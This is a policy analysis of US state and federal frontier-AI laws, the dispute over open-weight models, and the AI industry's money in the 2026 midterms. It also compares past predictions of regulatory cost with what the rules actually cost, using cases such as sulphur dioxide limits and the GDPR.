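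New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change within a single bill. The June 2025 version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, which gave some basis to the AI Alliance's prediction of a "de facto ban" on large open models. As with SB 1047, a developer could not have published a sufficiently dangerous model but could have published any other. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but the 2026 replacement text dropped the ban, so the "de facto ban" claim applies only to a version that New York will never enforce. The American Innovators Network's broader claim, that the bill would "stop AI innovation", did not fit either version, because neither regulated most AI developers.

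Critics of state laws object that companies will face a patchwork of 50 sets of rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that experience with other digital technologies has shown such a patchwork to be costly, confusing and self-defeating. The texts of the state laws allow a partial check. Illinois has joined California and New York in adopting a frontier law, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the three states' transparency rules "substantially identical". But New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York and Illinois also fine repeat offenders up to $3 million and require large developers to file ownership information, and Illinois adds an outside audit. A company could probably use one safety plan in all three states and follow the shortest deadline everywhere. So far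 the patchwork is a modest burden for large developers, though a fourth state could pass incompatible rules.

### The federal bills and pre-emption

Pre-emption means a national law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and later that year Republicans dropped another attempt at pre-emption from the annual defence bill. The White House then published a framework that asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House justified this by describing AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

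On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined reporting and audit duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Press coverage of the draft shows why the reading test should apply to everyone, not only to opponents of regulation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) has a headline that overstates the ban, because the draft spared laws of general application and laws about how companies offer or use AI after release. The headline has some basis, since some laws affect both development and use. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires changes to how a company trains its model. Bullock adds that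 no existing pre-emption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", and doubts that a court would limit it to the three frontier laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would force frontier labs "to open up their models". The draft required developers to give licensed auditors access to what they needed. It would not have required anyone to publish weights, though a reader might take the quoted phrase to mean open release.

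In July the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must also register, publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also undergo continuous assessment by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day.

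Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That description is fair for the top tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue test and, unlike New York's law, no exemption for universities.

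Under the bill, publishing an existing model's weights may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new report if it calls for a new risk assessment. The bill does not prohibit publication. The more serious restriction is that the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a developer's work on a model, or its release, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lapses within 45 days, and until a final order is issued, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them.

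These orders also extend to versions anyone makes by altering the model's weights, and by default to later models developers train largely on its outputs. They bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts "in concert" with them. They would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone, but they might bind a website that continued to host the weights. The maximum fine for violating an order is $10 million a day. SB 1047's phrase "controlled by a developer" would settle some of this doubt about who is bound.

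Opponents could fairly call this a power to halt AI development. To estimate the loss, they would have to compare that power with what the government already does without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock describes the legal basis as potentially questionable and says that the company received no due process. The FRONTIER Act would protect developers in one respect, by making its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

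The July bill also has a different pre-emption clause. The June draft would have blocked all state laws that specifically regulated model development, but only for three years. The July clause covers three subjects (disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports) and has no end date. It leaves states free to protect children, regulate the use of AI and apply general laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but leaves unclear whether duties already in force, such as those in SB 53, count as new.

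No federal law currently overrides the state frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has not become law, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow.

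### The claims beside the texts

| Rule | Who is covered | Effect on open release | Claim made | Does the text bear it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed September 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing; retrainers above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | Unlawful if the model or a derivative poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; otherwise lawful after tests | It would burden open-source AI and limit startups' access to advanced models (AI Alliance) | Partly. No open model of the time seems to have been covered, but the ban would have applied more strictly to open models |
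| The same | The same | Shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | The "kill switch" is incompatible with open distribution (r/LocalLLaMA members) | No, though the early drafts were unclear |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Lawful after publishing a report | State laws create a costly patchwork (Londono) | Slightly. The three state laws nearly match but differ in deadlines, fines, filings and audits |
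| RAISE Act, June 2025 bill (replaced) | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Unlawful if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A "de facto ban" on large open models | Partly, for the most dangerous models |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text (in force from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53, with universities exempt | Lawful after publishing a report | The same | No |
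| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue | Lawful after publishing a report | It freezes state consumer protections (Tech Times) | Mostly no, but laws that affect training are in doubt |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Lawful after publishing a report, unless an emergency order applies | It covers only a handful of companies (Franklin) | True of the higher tiers; the lowest has no revenue test |

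### How tiers go wrong

A tiered rule depends on where its boundaries fall, and a computing threshold can become too broad or too narrow as computing gets cheaper, depending on its wording. Take the earlier example of a training run of 10²⁶ operations whose cost falls from $100 million to $12.5 million in six years. SB 53 has no price test, so it would still cover that run, along with the many smaller developers who could by then afford one. SB 1047 also required a cost of $100 million, so it would no longer have covered the run. Ignoring inflation, a model would have needed about 8 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered, so SB 1047 would have stopped covering models as dangerous as those it was written to cover in 2024.

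Regular review can correct this only if officials can move the threshold both ways. SB 1047 let a state agency reset the computing threshold every year but kept the $100 million minimum in the statute. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years but allows officials only to raise the thresholds, not lower them. This protects small developers from a gradual expansion of the law. But if better methods made a model trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

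Vague descriptions of risk cause a different problem. The FRONTIER Act's auditors must judge whether a very large developer has reduced risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $5 billion in benefits and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If one auditor puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails, but if another puts it at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. Nobody yet has a reliable way to choose between these estimates. The bill reduces the problem by not fining a developer merely for an unfavourable assessment, but an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce.

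Vagueness can also make a law too weak. Bullock says that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan with little detail, because the law does not specify how much detail a plan needs. He also expects that, because Illinois's audits need only follow "generally accepted" standards, auditors will by default compete to give their paying clients the least trouble.

Finally, a tier can apply to people who give their work away. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power from a model's original training run together with any retraining "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a university group spends $5,000 retraining a published model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to create, then posts the result for free. If the original run counts towards the group's total, the group has become a frontier developer, which must publish a report and could be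 fined $1 million a day. The more natural reading counts only the computing the group did itself, but volunteers cannot easily pay a lawyer to confirm that. SB 1047 was much more burdensome overall but clearer on this point, because retraining a model made someone a developer only if they spent more than $10 million.

Revenue tests protect such people, but they leave gaps. Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that spends $10 billion of its investors' money and earns nothing stays in the lowest tier, so it needs neither a safety plan nor an audit. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a charity that spent over $100 million on a free model would have had the same duties as a company selling one. The charity would also have had no income from the model to pay for audits or damages, and the bill voided any licence term that passed liability on to users. Legislators could instead make free publishers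 liable only for careless testing before release, not for what strangers do to the model afterwards. That would remove much of the threat to open release, but people harmed by an altered copy might then be able to sue only whoever altered it, who may be anonymous, abroad or penniless.

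## Checking who gains from the claim

Most people who speak publicly about an AI safety rule stand to gain or lose money from it, but they may still be right. A landlord profits if voters believe that rent control reduces the supply of housing, but that profit has no bearing on whether it does. A speaker's interest affects only how much trust their word deserves before anyone has checked the evidence.

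An example with invented numbers shows how much a speaker's stake in a rule can matter. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposed rule would seriously harm innovation, and an academic with no stake says that it would. If the academic would say this 80% of the time when the harm was real and 20% of the time when it was not, the adviser should raise the estimate to 80%. Now suppose the speaker is instead a company that would lose sales under the rule. If it would predict harm 95% of the time when the harm was real and 90% of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise only to 51%. The company's prediction is weak evidence because it would probably have predicted harm either way. But the estimate still rises slightly, so the company's opposition is not a sign that the rule is harmless.

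A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence than one that serves it. A company that would profit from the rule would say that the rule harms innovation perhaps 20% of the time when this was true and 2% of the time when it was false. If the company says so, the adviser's estimate that the rule harms innovation should rise to 91%.

Knowing what a source stands to gain also helps a reader decide what to check more closely. A company that publishes an open letter knows rivals and reporters will read it, so it is more likely to leave out an awkward fact than to state a false one.

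### The July letters

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with published weights that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models. A White House official called these reports "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

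On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They said that competition among many developers would lower costs, and that customers who ran their own copies would keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models.

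They admitted that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked policymakers to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but not unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. Distillation is a cheap way to build a competing model, so defending it makes sense as a commercial request, though the independent developer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called the defence the letter's one surprising point.

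The letter does not mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026), although a Chinese model set off the dispute. The signatories argued that the government should not "prohibit open weights", but a ban on Chinese models would have left American companies free to publish their own weights. This is a mild case of the switch, since the letter's request to avoid premature restrictions also covers narrower limits. The letter discusses cyberattacks but omits biological weapons, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the clearest case where attackers might gain more than defenders.

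By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the same letter. The new names included OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Some signatories have shared interests. Microsoft owns GitHub, IBM owns Red Hat, and Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network, and all six signed. A signature from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, is better evidence than one from another company that sells chips or cloud computing, because EleutherAI has less money at stake.

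Around the same time, nearly 200 startups wrote to the administration through the new Little Tech Association. Their letter addressed Chinese models directly and asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die", a literal form of the innovation-or-death argument. He also complained that everyone would have to spend money on Anthropic, though only companies that survived could do so. The cost complaint is more believable, and the startups could support it by publishing what they spend on models now and what a closed model would cost them.

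Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open models. The headline is stronger than the article's evidence, at least for OpenAI. OpenAI had warned about distillation, but its spokesperson also said that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was more broadly concerned that nobody can recall published weights.

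Amodei answered the July letter in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he wanted to settle that question by testing.

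Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He did not add that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic, by making it harder for Chinese companies to build cheap rivals to its products. He may still be right about the military risks he gave as his main reason, but an adviser should ask for evidence of them from outside Anthropic.

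Each side also made statements against its own interest. Companies that profit from open models admitted that nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, and Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, rejected a ban on his free competitors. These statements are the easiest parts of the dispute to believe, although Anthropic lost little by Amodei's concession if a ban was unlikely anyway.

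The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Narrower proposals remain, including Senator Tom Cotton's plan, set out in a letter from his office, to bar federal contractors from using more Chinese models while building up American open ones. Opponents of that plan cannot simply reuse the arguments against a general ban, because most startups do not have federal contracts.

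### How each side earns its money

| Party | Main source of income | Rule that would help it | July letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Selling chips for AI | Few limits on open models or chip exports | Signed at the start |
| Meta | Advertising | Freedom to publish models without liability for other people's changes | Signed at the start |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Freedom for its customers to run any model | Signed at the start |
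| Venture investors | Growth in the value of startups | Light national rules that override state laws | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed at the start |
| Startups that use other companies' models | Products built on those models | Continued access to cheap open models, including Chinese ones | Many signed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Selling access to closed models | Limits on free rivals and on distillation | OpenAI signed late; Anthropic did not sign |

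Nvidia's interest is the most direct. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, so wider use of open models means more customers. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend less on its chips, partly by designing their own. Users of open models could eventually replace these two companies as Nvidia's main customers. Providing more computing to startups and researchers, as the letter requests, would also tend to increase chip sales.

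Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can give a model away without losing much income. A free model also reduces what rivals can charge for theirs. Microsoft rents out computing power whichever model its customers choose, but it has also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so cheap open models could hurt one part of its business while helping another.

For startups the main issue is price. Replit, which sells a software-building service and does not currently make its own models, signed the letter. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on a market where every company is spending heavily. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, a large company that also signed, plans to use Chinese open models for routine analysis and an American provider for its most sensitive work. Both companies would probably pay more under a ban, so they are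 good sources on its cost but not especially good ones on national security.

Closed-model companies have mixed interests in a ban on Chinese models. It would remove cheap competitors, but it would also set a precedent for the government to decide which models companies can offer. Forlini suggests that this precedent worried OpenAI, which had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI also has its own open model. An adviser who predicted OpenAI's position from its main product alone would have expected it to refuse to sign.

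### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape rules to serve themselves, for example to keep out rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, has made this charge repeatedly. In July he accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for legislation that included a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and Sacks called that "regulatory capture" too.

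The charge is plausible. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, so it could easily afford safety tests that would strain a smaller developer. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. But Kimi K3, the competitor that threatens Anthropic's prices, would almost certainly be capable enough to need the tests. An open model might also find the tests harder to pass, because testers would have to consider what happens after someone removes its safeguards.

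But the tests would also cover Anthropic's own models, and the company had already seen government intervention disrupt its business when the June export controls kept two of its models offline for nearly three weeks. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would probably have preferred a rule it could avoid. People at other AI companies share the concern. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a petition that month asking for tools to slow frontier development deliberately.

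A rule can both protect the public and enrich a large company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya took roughly this view of Anthropic's proposals, finding its cybersecurity concerns credible but warning that restricted access may favour large AI companies. In September, after Amodei called for slower development, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic's financial interest is a reason for officials with no stake in the company to set the tests and thresholds, and the same reasoning applies if the companies drafting the rules want them to be weak.

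The text of a rule can help show whether regulatory capture has happened. The heaviest duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act fall on the largest developers, which are the companies accused of capture, and don't apply to most of their competitors. The accusation would be stronger against a law that required every developer to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

Sacks's own preferences deserve the same scrutiny, because he is a venture capitalist and his industry gains from light regulation. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June he warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's AI strategy. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September he wanted product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Under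 product liability, people harmed by a product can sue its maker. But if courts held developers liable for other people's misuse, as the AI Alliance and CCIA feared would happen under New York's bill, product liability could discourage open release more than a safety test would.

### OpenAI's changes of position

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, which could withdraw a developer's licence for breaking safety standards. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous.

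The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because an agency could license a developer, much as states license doctors, without approving each model. But both systems would let officials stop a company's work, and Altman went from proposing one to warning against the other. OpenAI's interests had changed in the meantime. In 2023 it was well ahead of most competitors, and licensing might have slowed them more than it slowed OpenAI. By 2025 it had strong rivals in America and China, and waiting for approval would have delayed its own releases.

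Altman may also have changed his mind for other reasons. The 2025 hearing took place under an administration that opposed most AI regulation, and Chinese models had improved quickly. To find out which explanation was right, a senator could have asked him what he had learned since 2023 about the danger of the models or the cost of licensing. Either side would mislead people by quoting only one of the hearings.

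OpenAI's position on open models changed much faster. It held back from the letter on 24 July and signed that weekend, as did Google. OpenAI had warned about distillation earlier that week, but the letter defends it. The company could say it objected only to unlawful distillation, which the letter also criticises, but signing still made its position less clear. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described Altman as trying to take both sides, because OpenAI backed investment in open AI while selling closed models, and Altman said its researchers had helped to shape the employees' petition. In September he responded favourably to Amodei's call for slower development. Legislators should therefore ask OpenAI for its view of a specific clause, since its general statements have supported both openness and restraint.

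### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. News reports often combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, which was about twice as large. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries spent $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto groups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Crypto had the most expensive defeat, with more than $64 million spent on the Ohio Senate race. However, Duong points out that Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have given to the main networks of both industries.

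Leading the Future, the largest AI network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan reports that it started in August 2025 with around $100 million, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Its donors therefore include investors in startups that use open models and a leader of a company that sells closed ones, who disagree about some things but share an interest in fewer state rules.

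Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using the company's money on elections. But a gift that pays for a group's other work can free its remaining money for campaigns.

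The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Sledge attributes $21.3 million of this to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million in his favour. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you", according to Fortune (2026).

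The advertisements rarely made the case for or against AI regulation. During the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto groups' television advertisements and leaflets only occasionally alluded to their industries (Fortune, 2026). They promised instead to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies. One exception was an advertisement that a separate conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, ran in Kansas. It promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). If campaign strategists had thought that warnings about lost cures or a lost race with China would win votes, they would probably have used them more often. That they rarely did suggests that the argument was unpopular or unfamiliar, but has no bearing on whether it is true.

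AI groups did badly in the general election. By Stan's count, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost. White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Alliance for a Better Future lost in Kansas, Michigan, Maine and Iowa. Leading the Future had supported Laurie Buckhout in her primary in North Carolina's 1st District. She lost in November after the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her. But Public First succeeded in Colorado's 8th District, where it spent $600,000 to defeat the Republican incumbent.

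These results are weak evidence about what voters think of safety rules. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge, so there were few real tests. It was also a strong year for Democrats, who won control of Congress, and most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost. Many voters were also angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Public First nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The group had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama, win his primary, but he lost in November.

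## Comparing earlier predictions of ruin with what followed

An adviser can discount a company's prediction according to what the company stands to gain, and can also check how similar predictions turned out. This check involves finding a dated forecast, preferably with a number, finding the rule officials finally adopted, measuring what happened, and asking whether officials softened the rule because of the forecast.

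*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) mentions a small case that shows the method. In the early 1970s, American officials were setting a limit for hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle. They had an estimate that a limit of 0.5 parts per million would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Officials set the limit at 0.5, farmers took steps to protect their herds, and three cows had to be destroyed. If officials had set a looser limit, the survival of the herds would have been little evidence of whether the forecast was right.

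### Predicted and actual costs of American rules

Harrington and his colleagues worked at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. They searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts, and found 25 rules with both an official cost estimate made beforehand and a fairly detailed study done afterwards. Most were federal rules on pollution or workplace safety; four came from California and three from other countries. They called a forecast accurate if the result fell within its stated margin of error or within 25% of its central figure.

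| What officials forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Officials overestimated total costs six times as often as they underestimated them. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the number of underestimates for unit costs, six, as the number for total costs.) The two main federal agencies erred about equally in both directions on unit costs, while state and foreign agencies overestimated them in six of seven cases.

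The forecasts were wrong partly because they left out later inventions. Officials usually have to name an existing technology that companies could use to comply, so they base their estimates on that technology. The direct costs of complying with a 1974 limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, were 20–25% of the forecast. Within a year of the rule, manufacturers had a new process that reduced exposure and improved production.

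Some rules cost less than forecast but also achieved less, as Harrington and colleagues point out. Spending on a 1976 standard for coke ovens fell far below the forecast mainly because many companies did not fully comply. Lead smelters met a 1978 standard largely by giving workers protective gear instead of cleaning the air, which still contained too much lead in 1994.

Agencies also tend to soften rules before adopting them, sometimes only days before, without updating the cost estimate. An earlier study of twelve rules found that every one had cost-saving changes during drafting. Companies complain when an official estimate is too low but have no reason to when it is too high, so officials correct more of the low estimates.

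These results are only indirect evidence about industry's predictions, because the team deliberately tested regulators' forecasts. They cite a 1980 consultancy study that compared both regulators' and industry's forecasts with later spending on pollution control. The Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts ranged from 26% below actual spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. But that study used broad spending totals that did not separate one rule from another.

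The official estimates also left out lost innovation and discouraged investment, which are hard to attribute to a single rule. So a rule could cost less than expected to obey and still prevent valuable inventions. Officials have also misjudged benefits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that later reviews at Resources for the Future covered 22 rules or requirements and found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25% and underestimated those of six.

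### Sulphur dioxide and CFCs

The best-known failed forecast by an industry concerns acid rain. In 1990 Congress required American power stations to emit less sulphur dioxide. It created a limited number of tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Early industry estimates had put the cost of cutting emissions as high as $1,500 a ton. An allowance cost about $75 in 1997 and about $150 when Harrington and colleagues wrote.

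Analysts had assumed that scrubbers would capture 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide in exhaust gases, but they captured about 95%. Engineers had thought that older boilers could burn a mixture with at most 5% low-sulphur coal, but experiments showed that 40% was possible. Trading rewarded companies for finding such savings. Cheaper rail transport also brought low-sulphur coal to more power stations. This and other changes unrelated to the law would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway.

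But comparing $1,500 with $150 probably exaggerates the industry's error, because an allowance price reflects the cost of avoiding one more ton, which can be far below the average cost. Suppose a company pays $50 million for a scrubber that removes 200,000 tons over its life and costs $60 a ton to run. The average cost is $310 a ton, but once the scrubber is built, the company gains by selling a spare allowance for anything above $60. Harrington and colleagues judged that the government had overestimated the cost per ton but was about right on total costs for the law's first phase. Companies had spent heavily on scrubbers and had cut emissions early to save allowances for later.

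The phase-out of CFCs, refrigerants and solvents that damage the ozone layer, shows how much the date of a forecast can matter. A May 1986 report by the research organisation RAND, published sixteen months before governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, overestimated the cost. The Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of August 1988 was much closer to the actual cost. In between, chemists had looked for substitutes. In 1986 nobody could make HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners.

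Delays make predictions of ruin harder to score. If an industry's protests delay a rule, engineers have longer to find a cheap way to comply, and the protests then look exaggerated. If the rule had applied at once, the cost might have been close to the forecast. But delay does not always help. Officials introduced a vehicle inspection programme well after its 1992 deadline, and it still cost more per unit of pollution than they had predicted.

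### Why failed forecasts are easier to find

A list of cases like these can make industry look wrong nearly every time, partly because it includes only rules that were adopted. Suppose legislators consider 100 rules, companies predict ruin from each, and the companies are right about 30. Legislators drop 25 of those 30, along with 10 of the harmless 70. Of the 65 rules they adopt, only 5 do the predicted damage, so companies appear to have been right 8% of the time instead of 30%. California's SB 1047 is missing from any such list because the governor vetoed it, and nobody can observe what it would have done.

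Experts may also misremember failed forecasts. Several whom Harrington and colleagues consulted thought there was detailed evidence that forecasts for particular rules had been wrong, but the team could not find it. Eight of the 25 rules the team did find used trading, fees or similar incentives, which are rare in regulation and especially likely to cost less than expected. The team acknowledged that this may have biased its results. A fair check therefore has to include rules that researchers have blamed for reducing innovation, and two of the most detailed studies of such rules come from Europe.

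### Europe's data protection law and the missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave people in the EU more control over their personal data and set fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019, with measures of how many people used each one.

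About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number available fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to under 2 million a year later. The apps that left had few users and together held about 3% of the market, so their departure alone did little harm.

The fall in new apps matters more. Janßen and colleagues estimated that 47% fewer apps entered the store after the law. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40%, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. If they could, they would have abandoned mostly the bad ones. The team used a model of how readily users switch between apps to calculate that the law would eventually reduce the value users got from the store by about a third.

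The team had no good comparison group because the law covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, wherever they are based. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. That could mean that the law affected developers worldwide, as the team believes, or that something else was causing apps to leave everywhere.

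Kollnig and Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), argued that the apps disappeared because Google was clearing out old, copied and non-compliant ones at the time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect, which looks more like a decision by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before the law. Their explanation also has a gap, because one of the rules they blame, which required apps to support recent versions of Android, dates from late 2018, according to one of their own references, after the largest wave of departures.

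Janßen and colleagues found that new entries on Apple's store also halved, so a purge by Google does not easily explain the fall in new apps. But entries on both stores had begun to fall before the law applied. Developers may have been anticipating it, or the app market may have been maturing. Janßen's team also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether. It is good evidence that the law stopped some products, but it doesn't support an estimate as large as half.

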